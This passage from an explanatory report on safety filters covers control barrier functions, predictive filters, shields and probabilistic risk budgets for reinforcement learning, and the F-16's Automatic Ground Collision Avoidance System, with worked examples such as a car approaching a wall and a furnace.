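Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum. A learning program had to swing it from hanging straight down (0 degrees) to pointing straight up (180 degrees) with a weak motor. The pendulum had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so it could overshoot the upright position by only 5 degrees. The terminal set contained states within 30 degrees of straight down with speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, where the controller could switch the motor off.

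The filter started with data only from around the bottom of the swing. It learned a model that estimated its own uncertainty, and it rejected plans through states where that uncertainty was too high. After each attempt it updated the model, so later plans could go further. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The learning program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit, whereas it broke the limits when run without the filter.

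For every choice of ε, the theorem behind the filter guarantees that the system stays safe with the required probability if the model error is small enough, but it does not specify how small the error must be for a particular machine. The researchers chose the values for the pendulum by running simulations, so the safety of this example depends partly on testing.

### When the filter finds no solution

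A barrier filter can fail to find an action for several reasons. The barrier function may be invalid, as with the rule u ≤ d − 2v. Two valid barrier functions may also conflict. If one requires the car to brake at 0.9 metres per second squared or harder because of a wall ahead, and the other limits braking to 0.5 because of a truck behind, no action satisfies both. A disturbance may also push the system out of the safe set. Once h is negative, the condition requires h to rise, but no action can make it rise for the approaching car.

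Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for these cases, even though the filter does not otherwise need one. For the car, the backup would brake fully, which can no longer prevent a collision but reduces the speed of impact as much as possible.

Predictive filters can fall back on the rest of an earlier plan, but that plan is reliable only if the model error has stayed within its bound. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second planning problem, which always has a solution. Its constraints are soft, meaning that they can be violated at a penalty that depends on the size of the violation. They prove that solving this problem steers the system back towards states where the original problem has a solution, and that the new problem also defines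 a barrier function. They demonstrate the method on numerical examples.

The penalty has to be large enough that the filter violates the limit only when the limit cannot be met. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a sufficiently large penalty proportional to the violation gives the same answer as a strict limit whenever the strict limit can be met. With a smaller penalty, the filter might allow a slight, avoidable violation to stay closer to the primary controller's proposed action.

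### Correction compared with switching

The filters behave differently when the car starts at rest 2.0 metres from the wall and the primary controller commands full acceleration throughout. The switching filter allows 1.4 seconds of full acceleration, then brakes fully. A barrier filter with α = 1 that could adjust continuously would start to intervene at 0.73 metres per second, let the speed rise to about 0.9 metres per second, and never brake at more than about half strength. However, the car would approach the wall more slowly. After 2.7 seconds it would still be nearly 30 centimetres away, compared with 4.5 centimetres under the switching filter.

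A predictive filter can brake abruptly. On the same run, it allows 14 cycles of full acceleration, brakes at 71% strength for one cycle, and then brakes fully. It makes the smallest possible correction in each cycle, so it delays braking until almost no other safe action remains.

| | Switching | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Abrupt, with possible chatter | Gradual if α is small | Can be nearly as abrupt as switching |
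| Computation in each cycle | A set test or a simulation | One small quadratic program | A search over an N-step plan |
| Work beforehand | A backup controller and a safe or terminal set | A valid barrier function | A terminal set and margins for error |
| If there is no solution | The backup acts | Needs a separate backup or soft constraints | Follows the rest of an earlier plan |

Hobbs and colleagues tested two switching filters and two barrier filters on a simulation of the car, which started 1.75 metres from the wall. The barrier filters intervened more gradually and kept the car slightly further inside the safe set. The researchers attribute the extra caution to the α term, which designers can adjust. The Robotarium uses a barrier filter on its physical robots, and Hobbs and colleagues list other applications, including lane keeping, Segway-like balancing machines and a motorised cycle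 for rehabilitation.

In their 2026 review, Schoellig and colleagues do not name a best method. A barrier function takes little computation to use once engineers have it, while a predictive filter has to solve a planning problem in every cycle. If the model and limits are linear, that problem is a quadratic program. Otherwise it is generally nonconvex, so the solver may miss a plan that exists, and the filter then has to use its earlier plan even though a better one was available.

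### Finding a valid barrier function

The main objection to barrier filters is that a suitable barrier function h is hard to find. The quadratic program is easy to solve once h is known, but h must describe a set of states in which the machine can always stay, using its actual motors and brakes. Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods for finding barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots.

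Limiting a conserved physical quantity sometimes gives a barrier function. A spacecraft's rotational energy stays constant while it tumbles freely with its thrusters off, so a limit on that energy is a valid barrier. Hobbs and colleagues use this example with a spacecraft that is harder to turn about two of its axes than about the third. If the actual safety rule is a maximum rotation speed of 1 radian per second, an energy limit strict enough to enforce it about the third axis allows only 0.65 radians per second about the other two, so it forbids many safe rotations.

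#### Barriers from backup trajectories

A filter can also derive its barrier conditions from a simulated recovery. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that simulates the backup controller from the current state. Every point on the simulated path must satisfy a barrier condition, and the path must end in the terminal set. To relate these conditions to the current action, the filter computes how a small change in the current state would move each later point.

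For the car, the simulated path is full braking, and the distance left is smallest when the car stops. At 2.0 metres and 1.9 metres per second, with α = 10, the strictest condition along the path limits the acceleration to 0.026, the same limit that the formula for h gave. The designer supplied only the failure set, the braking controller and the terminal set.

This method still requires a careful choice of α. With α = 1, the condition at a point about 0.45 seconds into the simulated braking would require a deceleration of 1.45 metres per second squared, which the car cannot deliver. The backup controller must also be smooth, so a command that jumps between limits must be replaced by a smooth approximation. Since the path contains infinitely many points, the program checks a finite number and tightens the conditions at those points to cover the gaps between them. In the spacecraft simulation,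 it checked points 0.05 seconds apart over a 3-second recovery.

#### Value functions as barriers

In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the value function V is the smallest future safety margin under the best control. V is also a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth enough. For the car without disturbances, V is d − v²/2, which is half of h. Using V as the barrier function combines the largest possible safe set with gradual intervention.

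It does not remove the computing problem, because the usual way to calculate V still needs a grid. Hsu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because methods of finding barrier functions become less scalable as they become more general. They describe research that approximates V during operation, only near the current state. This avoids the grid but only approximates the largest safe set.

#### Learned barriers

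Engineers can instead train h on examples. Hsu and colleagues describe one approach that fits h to expert demonstrations, then verifies it using limits on how quickly the functions involved can change. If the barrier condition holds by a large enough margin at closely spaced states, it also holds between them. The number of states to check grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

Another approach trains a neural network on samples labelled safe and unsafe. Even if the network fits the samples, the barrier condition may not hold elsewhere, and the machine may not always have an action that satisfies it. The quadratic program does not check whether h is valid, so a filter with an invalid h can return an exact solution in every cycle and still steer the machine into a state from which it cannot recover.

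## Shields computed from finite models

A shield is a filter built from a list of the actions that are safe in each state. If engineers describe a system with a finite number of states, a program can make this list by examining every state. A barrier function, by contrast, is hard to find and verify because it has to satisfy its condition in infinitely many states.

*Shield Synthesis* (Roderick Bloem and co-workers, 2015) introduced shields for reactive systems, which are circuits and programs that continually respond to inputs. The shield replaces any output that would break a rule. After a violation, a "k-stabilizing" shield may depart from the system's outputs for at most k steps in a row. Some rules have no k-stabilizing shield for any finite k, even though a system that obeys the rule exists.

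*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of its actions. The program has to try some bad actions before it can learn to avoid them, so the shield has to work from the first step. Like the perfect filter described earlier, the shield may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety.

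### The safety game

Some rules concern only the current state, such as "the tank must never hold less than 1 litre". Others depend on what happened earlier, such as "once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds", so the program needs memory to check them. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and software translates them into an automaton. An automaton is a finite set of memory states with instructions for moving between them, some of which mean that the system has broken the rule.

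The program computes the shield as follows:

1. It takes a finite model, which lists every possible next state for each state and action.
2. It pairs each state of the model with each memory state of the automaton. The pairs form a larger model called the product.
3. It treats the product as a game, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The environment picks which of the possible next states follows the controller's action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches a failure state.
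4. It removes the failure states. Then it removes every state in which each available action could lead to a state already removed, and repeats this step until nothing more changes.

If W₀ contains all states except failures, each round of removal computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = all states in Wᵢ with at least one action whose possible next states are all in Wᵢ.

The rounds must end because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the largest safe set of the product. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead out of the region. At least one such action always exists, so the shield doesn't need a separate backup controller.

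#### A five-state example

Suppose a furnace can be cold, warm or hot, and it must never be hot for three cycles in a row. The controller can switch the heater on or off each cycle. A hot furnace may take some time to cool after the heater goes off. The automaton counts consecutive hot cycles, so the product has two hot states, "Hot 1" and "Hot 2", for the first and second hot cycles in a row.

| State | Next state with heater on | Next state with heater off |
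|---|---|---|
| Cold | Warm | Cold |
| Warm | Hot 1 | Cold |
| Hot 1 | Hot 2 | Warm or Hot 2 |
| Hot 2 | Failure | Warm or Failure |

In the first round, the program removes Hot 2, because the environment can force a failure even if the heater is off. In the second round, it removes Hot 1, because either action could lead to Hot 2. In the third round, it keeps Warm, because switching the heater off leads to Cold, although heating leads to Hot 1. It also keeps Cold, and the removal ends.

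The shield therefore allows both actions when the furnace is cold and only "off" when it is warm. The rule permits two hot cycles in a row, but the shield never lets the furnace become hot because, in the model, a hot furnace may stay hot for any number of cycles.

If engineers can show that a hot furnace always cools to warm within one cycle of switching off, the "off" column for Hot 1 and Hot 2 contains only Warm. The program then removes only the failure state, and the shield blocks only heating in Hot 2.

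### Shields before and after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the primary controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the controller choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the furnace is warm, a pre-shield offers only "off", while a post-shield that receives "on" sends "off" to the heater instead.

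Pre-shields and post-shields can use the same computed result. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-shield by choosing one action from the pre-shield's list of allowed actions. To interfere as little as possible, the post-shield keeps the controller's action whenever that action is on the list.

A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement when several actions are safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let the designer choose this rule. The replacement could be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learning program rates highest.

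A pre-shield works only with controllers that can choose from a given list of actions, which many learning algorithms cannot do without modification. A post-shield works with any controller, but its corrections can distort what a learning program learns.

### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to failure, however unlikely the failure is. If every action carries some risk, as it might for a robot on a slippery floor, no state remains in the winning region. A probabilistic shield instead permits actions whose risk is within a chosen limit.

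Its model is a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters, such as the count of hot cycles in the furnace example.

Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a failure from state s. It is 1 in a failure state. The risk of an action is the average of V over the possible next states:

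risk(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield allows only the least risky action.

Suppose a hot furnace has a 90% chance of cooling to warm in each cycle with the heater off. Switching off in Hot 2 then has a 10% risk. Switching off in Hot 1 has a 1% risk, because the furnace would have to stay hot for two cycles in a row. Heating a warm furnace leads to Hot 1, so it also has a 1% risk.

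| State | Risk of heating | Risk of switching off | Original shield allows | Shield with δ = 1% allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0 | Both | Both |
| Warm | 1% | 0 | Off | Both |
| Hot 1 | 10% | 1% | State removed | Off |
| Hot 2 | 100% | 10% | State removed | Off, as the least risky |

### Small risks add up

Like the per-cycle limits mentioned earlier, this threshold does not limit the total risk. If each step independently has a probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

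1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% risk per step, this is about 63% over 100 steps and 95% over 300.

The furnace example has the same problem. The calculated 1% risk of heating assumes that the controller will take no unnecessary risks afterwards. But if the furnace cools to warm again, the shield repeats the calculation and allows another 1% risk. A controller that heats the furnace every time it is warm has a 63% chance of causing a failure within 100 heatings. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem here, because any value below 1% would stop the controller from ever heating a warm furnace.

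In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) find the same flaw in shields that compare each action's risk with that of the safest alternative. In their example, an agent faces three 10% risks in a row and can avoid only the first two. The safest behaviour fails 10% of the time. Such a shield can allow all three risks, for a 27.1% chance of failure.

### Limiting the total risk

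A shield could track past risks and stop the controller when it has used up its allowance. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield, even one that does this, can be safe and also leave every safe controller alone. If the limit is zero, the original type of shield has both properties.

In the proof's example, a coin toss sends a robot into corridor A or corridor B. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The robot is allowed to crash in at most 50% of runs. A controller that takes the shortcut only in A meets this limit, as does one that takes it only in B, but a controller that takes the shortcut in both corridors always crashes.

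In any one run, the shield observes only one corridor. If it allows the shortcut in both corridors, the third controller crashes every time. If it blocks the shortcut in either, it interferes with a controller that was within the limit. The right decision depends on what the controller would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

#### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

An optimistic shield calculates risk as if the controller had behaved as safely as possible in the unseen branches. For each choice, it multiplies the extra risk compared with the safest alternative by the probability of the history that led to the choice, then adds up the results. It never blocks a controller that meets the limit, but it can let through one that doesn't.

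Suppose the furnace starts warm, the total limit is 2.5%, and the controller heats whenever the furnace is warm and switches off whenever it is hot. The first heating adds 1% to the total. If the furnace cools immediately, which has a probability of 90%, the second heating adds 0.9%. A third would add 0.81% and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it.

But there is a 9% chance that the furnace stays hot for a second cycle after the first heating and then cools. On that branch, the next heating adds only 0.09% to the total, and later ones add even less. The total never exceeds 1.9%, so the shield lets the controller continue until the furnace fails. This branch alone gives a failure probability of 9%.

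A pessimistic shield is computed as if the controller had acted as dangerously as possible on the unseen branches. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments the shield allowed the same actions as one that permits no risk.

#### Building a shield from recorded choices

The more useful shields lie between these extremes. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then adds recorded choices one at a time. After each addition, it calculates the highest failure probability that any controller could reach under the enlarged shield, and keeps the choice only if this probability is within the limit. In the corridor example, it would accept the first shortcut in the records and reject the other, so the order of the records affects which behaviour the shield allows.

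The program can also collect choices during operation. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, then checks after the run whether to add it. Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. The shield would permit the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot was in, A or B, so a controller that takes both shortcuts would crash every time.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on simulated tasks with agents that ignored safety. The table compares a shield that permits no avoidable risk, a shield that limits the extra risk of each action, and a shield built from recorded choices. Each cell gives the failure probability, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

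| Task | Limit on total risk | No avoidable risk | Limit on each action | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% |
| Managing battery power | 5% | 0% / 77% | 48% / 100% | 5% / 85% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 5% | 0% / 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 5% / 26% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 0% / 16% | 14% / 92% | 20% / 74% |

The shields built from records used almost all the permitted risk without exceeding the limit. On the small drone map, though, this made little difference to the agent because its shield still blocked three quarters of its actions. On the large map, limiting each action gave the agent more freedom and happened to stay within the limit, but almost half the power-management runs failed with the same method.

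Building these shields took a lot of data. In most tests, the share of allowed actions approached its final value after about 40,000 additions. The guarantee also requires the probabilities in the model to be exactly right.

### Shields from learned probabilities

Engineers often have to estimate the probabilities from data. Suppose they switch off a hot furnace 30 times and it stays hot once. The simplest estimate of the probability that it stays hot is 1/30, or 3.3%. The estimated risk of heating a warm furnace is then 3.3% × 3.3%, or about 0.11%. If the true probability is 10%, the true risk is 1%, and a shield with a 0.5% threshold would wrongly allow heating. In about 18% of 30-trial experiments, a furnace with that true probability would stay hot no more than once.

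A robust shield calculates risk from the worst value in each probability's interval. For one result in 30 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 0.08% to 17.2%. The worst-case risk of heating is 17.2% × 17.2%, or about 3%, so the shield blocks heating. With 300 results in 3,000 trials, the upper limit falls to about 11% and the worst-case risk to 1.2%.

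*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence intervals for transition probabilities with a limit on total risk. All the intervals must hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the shield as a whole. Sampling cannot prove that a transition never happens, so engineers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for those that are.

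#### Carrying a risk budget

In this design, the agent chooses an action and divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. Each new budget must also cover the unavoidable risk in its state.

This solves the problem with the two corridors because the agent has to commit before the coin toss. With a budget of 50%, it can assign 100% to one corridor and 0% to the other, but not 100% to both.

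For the furnace with known probabilities and a total limit of 2.5%, the agent starts with the whole budget and heats. When it switches off in Hot 1, it must reserve a 10% budget for Hot 2, which it has a 10% chance of reaching. This uses 1 percentage point of the original 2.5% and leaves up to 1.67% for the warm state, since 0.9 × 1.67% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.5%. The agent can heat once more, which leaves at most 0.74%, too little for a third heating. If the furnace reaches Hot 2, the unavoidable risk there uses the whole 10%, so the agent may not heat a warm furnace again. The total failure probability is 1.9%.

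#### Testing robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shields with one built from a single estimated value, or point estimate, for each probability. They tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. For each state and action, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator.

The point-estimate shield often failed to meet the required safety level with small to moderate samples, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level wherever the program could construct them. With very few samples in the slippery Pac-Man game, the intervals were so wide that no policy satisfied the limit in the worst case. With more data, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

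The researchers measured safety on only 15 runs per evaluation and averaged the results over three training runs. This is too little data to confirm a failure rate of a few per cent, so the exact limit rests on the proof. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, including dangerous ones.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that have to collect the data while operating. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. The agent then has little chance to find out whether the risk is only 10%. An optimistic shield uses the lower value and allows the action.

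The robust version was not always safer in the tests. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it. The intervals for this route became narrow while those for other routes stayed wide, so the shield kept the agent on the route even if a safer one existed.

### Looking a few steps ahead

An online shield calculates risks only for the states the system could reach from its current state within a few steps, rather than for every state. This can still take a lot of computation. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, there are 12 branches per step and up to 248,832 paths after five steps, although many may lead to the same states.

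A short lookahead can miss danger beyond its last step, as can a simulated recovery without a terminal set. Brorholt and colleagues measured this effect by computing a shield for all states at once and varying the number of steps it considered. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The shield was meant to keep the risk within the lookahead below 5%.

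| Lookahead (steps) | Unsafe runs, crossroads | Unsafe runs, gravity | Average reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In crossroads, every lookahead up to 75 steps was as bad as the shortest one, so increasing the lookahead slightly would not have shown that a safe value was near. In gravity, the longer lookahead made the agent safer, but the agent lost nearly all its reward. In the aircraft task, a lookahead longer than 25 steps made no difference because each run ended after 20. A lookahead that covers the whole task avoids missing later dangers, but a task that runs continuously has no end for the lookahead to reach.

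### Too many states

The number of states multiplies with every added component, as it does in the grids used for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. One robot on a grid of 21 by 15 squares has 315 possible positions. Two robots have 99,225 combined positions and four have nearly 10 billion, not counting speeds, battery levels or the memory states of the automaton.

The model used to compute a shield can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. A model for avoiding collisions needs the robots' positions, but probably not the contents of the packages they carry. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the computation needed depends on the size of this reduced model, so the complete system can be much larger. The shield also needs a function that translates each sensor reading into a state of the reduced model. If this function returns the wrong state, the shield looks up the wrong actions.

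The reduced model may still be too large. Pranger and Könighofer say their software stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. They plan to use symbolic methods, which represent many states with one formula. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' experiments had about 87,000 states. Once the program had computed the basic risks, even the slowest shield on that model handled about 900 decisions per second, so building large models is more difficult than using them.

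### Making a continuous system finite

Engineers can compute a shield for a machine with continuous position and speed by dividing its states into cells and treating each cell as one state. Alshiekh and colleagues require this finite model to be conservative. If an action can take the system from some point in cell A to some point in cell B, the model must list B as a possible next state of A.

Like an oversized forecast box, the model then includes behaviour that the real system doesn't have. Suppose the cells for the car approaching a wall are 0.5 metres wide in distance and 0.5 metres per second wide in speed. A car moving at 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second covers at most 15 centimetres in a 0.1-second cycle. If it starts near the edge of a distance cell, it may cross into the next one, so the model must allow this. But it does not record where in the new cell the car is, so the environment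 can move the car one cell closer in every cycle, which is a speed of 5 metres per second.

The brakes have the opposite problem. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.1 metres per second in a cycle, so a car at 1.4 metres per second slows to 1.3 and remains in the same speed cell. In the game, the environment can keep the car in that cell forever, however hard it brakes. The program would therefore remove every state in which the car is approaching, because no such car could stop in the model. The furnace model has the same kind of error, since it allows the furnace to stay hot forever. Speed cells 0.1 metres per second wide would fix the braking model, because each cycle of full braking would move the car down exactly one cell.

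Using only the centre of each cell would avoid the excess caution but could miss real dangers. In the cell with distances from 1.5 to 2.0 metres and speeds from 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second, a car at the centre needs 1.53 metres to stop and has 1.75, but a car in the worst corner needs 2.0 metres and has only 1.5.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses several sample points instead of one. With as few as three, the researchers obtained a shield they found to be "statistically safe", meaning that it passed tests of the resulting behaviour. A dangerous point could still exist between the samples.

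#### Bounding the error

As with learned barriers, a limit on how quickly the result can change bounds the error between grid points. Suppose the probability of staying safe changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and every state is within δ of a grid point. The value at the nearest grid point is then wrong by at most Lδ, which the program can subtract to get a conservative estimate.

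Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use a bound of this kind for systems with unknown probabilities. They look for a set of states in which some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They work backwards from the last step, much like the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation but with probabilities instead of safety margins.

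Small errors can accumulate in such a calculation. If the program subtracts 0.1 percentage points at each of 50 steps, it may underestimate the probability of staying safe by up to 5 percentage points. Halving the grid spacing halves the error but doubles the number of grid points along every dimension, so a model with six state variables needs 64 times as many grid points.

The statistical guarantee from Hashimoto and colleagues also applies only to a set chosen before the program looks at the data. In practice, the program uses the same data to search for a good set and repeatedly updates the shield. The researchers therefore call the resulting set a candidate and describe the updating procedure as a practical template that needs a separate argument to certify it.

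## Systems in service: aircraft, trains and insulin pumps

Most of the experiments described so far were simulated, but simpler checks have protected pilots, train passengers and people with diabetes for years. The three systems described here each make one kind of forecast and rely on very simple backup actions. Their designers had to decide how early the systems should intervene, based largely on how much harm or disruption a needless intervention would cause.

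### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA spent nearly three decades on the research behind it and began test flights with an F-16 in 2009, according to the company's *Auto GCAS*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force started installing it in operational F-16s in September 2014.

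The pilot is the primary controller. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The system uses simulation-based switching. It forecasts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, then compares it with a stored map of ground heights plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the manoeuvre starts. It ends as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

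An aircraft in a steep dive loses a lot of height while it recovers. If it flies at a constant speed v and pulls n g from a dive at an angle γ below the horizontal, the height it loses before levelling out is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. In a 45-degree dive at 335 metres per second, a 5 g pull takes about 6.5 seconds and uses up about 810 metres. If the aircraft needs a second to roll upright first, it falls another 237 metres. The recovery therefore has to start at least 1,050 metres above the ground, before any buffer.

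The F-16's system uses the same manoeuvre in every situation. Hobbs and colleagues contrast it with a system for avoiding other aircraft, which considers nine, and with designs for small drones and cargo aircraft, which consider three or more. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work, then perform it. A short list suits the limited computing power of older aircraft, and pilots trust a manoeuvre they recognise from their training.

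### The recovery of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the low altitude. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover.

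Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. According to Fighter Sweep, a website run by pilots, the aircraft was then at 8,760 feet (2,670 metres) and travelling at 652 knots (about 335 metres per second). It rolled level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Just under 30 seconds had passed since the pilot lost control.

The pilot and his instructor later met the system's testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died in 2001 with the photographer Judson Brohmer when their F-16 flew into the ground. The commander of the test squadron said Auto GCAS, which their aircraft did not have, could have saved them.

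### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The definition of a checker given earlier puts safety first and closeness to the primary controller's wishes second. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements differently:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The "do no harm" rules deal with dangers that the recovery itself could cause. For example, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is close by. It must not act when the F-16 is flying too slowly or with its nose too high relative to the airflow, because a hard pull could then make the aircraft uncontrollable. It also must not act if a component it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery or start one by hand.

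Under the "do not interfere" rules, the system must not act during landings. A checker that used only the aircraft's path and the terrain could mistake a landing for an impending crash. The rules also require an off switch, a choice of protection levels, a notice to the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and a recording of each recovery.

Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. The proof of the Safety Filter Theorem assumes that the filter is on in every cycle, but an F-16 pilot who finds it annoying can switch it off. Ranking collision prevention third may have prevented more collisions than ranking it first would have, because it gave pilots less reason to switch the filter off.

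### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid interfering, the developers had to define a needless recovery precisely. They called a recovery nuisance-free if it started after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They measured this by time available, which is the number of seconds the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-forces. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when waiting any longer would have felt uncomfortable, then rated the recovery's timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. The developers used these results to decide that a recovery counted as nuisance-free if the time available was less than 1.5 seconds.

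This leaves a window of 1.5 seconds between acting too early and acting too late. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 237 metres per second, so the window covers about 356 metres of height. In a 10-degree dive at 400 knots, it covers about 54 metres. Errors in the terrain map, the navigation system and the model of the aircraft have to fit inside the window, along with the safety buffer. The requirements therefore include terrain data accurate enough to avoid both collisions and nuisance recoveries.

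Pilots can choose how conservative the forecast is by selecting one of two protection levels. The "norm" mode has buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" mode reduces them for low-level flight, when the normal buffers would cause needless recoveries, but it gives less protection.

### What made pilots trust it

Hobbs and colleagues describe research on why pilots accepted Auto GCAS. Pilots trusted the system more because it had an off switch, used a familiar manoeuvre and showed symbols on the head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's line of sight. Test pilots also trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable. People tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake, so the developers aimed for very few false alarms.

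The website Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots, and none disliked the system. These interviews are weaker evidence than the psychological research because Fighter Sweep does not claim that the pilots were representative.

### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

Before the system entered service, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If the recoveries had been independent and typical of real emergencies, this would give 95% confidence that fewer than one recovery in 500 would fail. But test pilots choose their dives, so the result is weaker evidence about unusual emergencies.

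Auto GCAS made its first save within months of installation, when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. The recovery of the unconscious student was the fourth confirmed save, according to Jackman (2016), *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. By then, more than 600 F-16s had the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* later put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. The latest official count, in the laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

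Some saves are easier to confirm than false alarms. For example, an unconscious pilot diving at 335 metres per second, a few seconds from the ground, would almost certainly have died if the system had not intervened.

According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 deaths occur in "controlled flight into terrain", meaning that a working aircraft hits the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths. The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, and the laboratory doesn't publish counts of aircraft lost with Auto GCAS on board or of needless recoveries. An aircraft with Auto GCAS can still be lost even if the forecast is perfect, because the pilot may have switched the system off or the rules may forbid a recovery in the aircraft's current condition.

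Several recent losses involved aircraft without Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea at night. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that Taiwan had asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018, and that two more pilots died in 2020 and 2022 after losing consciousness under high g-forces. Auto GCAS needs digital flight controls, but Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones, so engineers had to develop a partly digital replacement. A former instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

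Taiwan's defence minister hoped to begin installation by the end of 2026 and finish a year later. In October 2026, Taiwan and the US were still testing the flight software that the US had released in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Lockheed Martin will also supply the system for Israeli F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, וואלה's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported in December. The F-35 has had a version since 2019.

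### Braking curves in the European Train Control System

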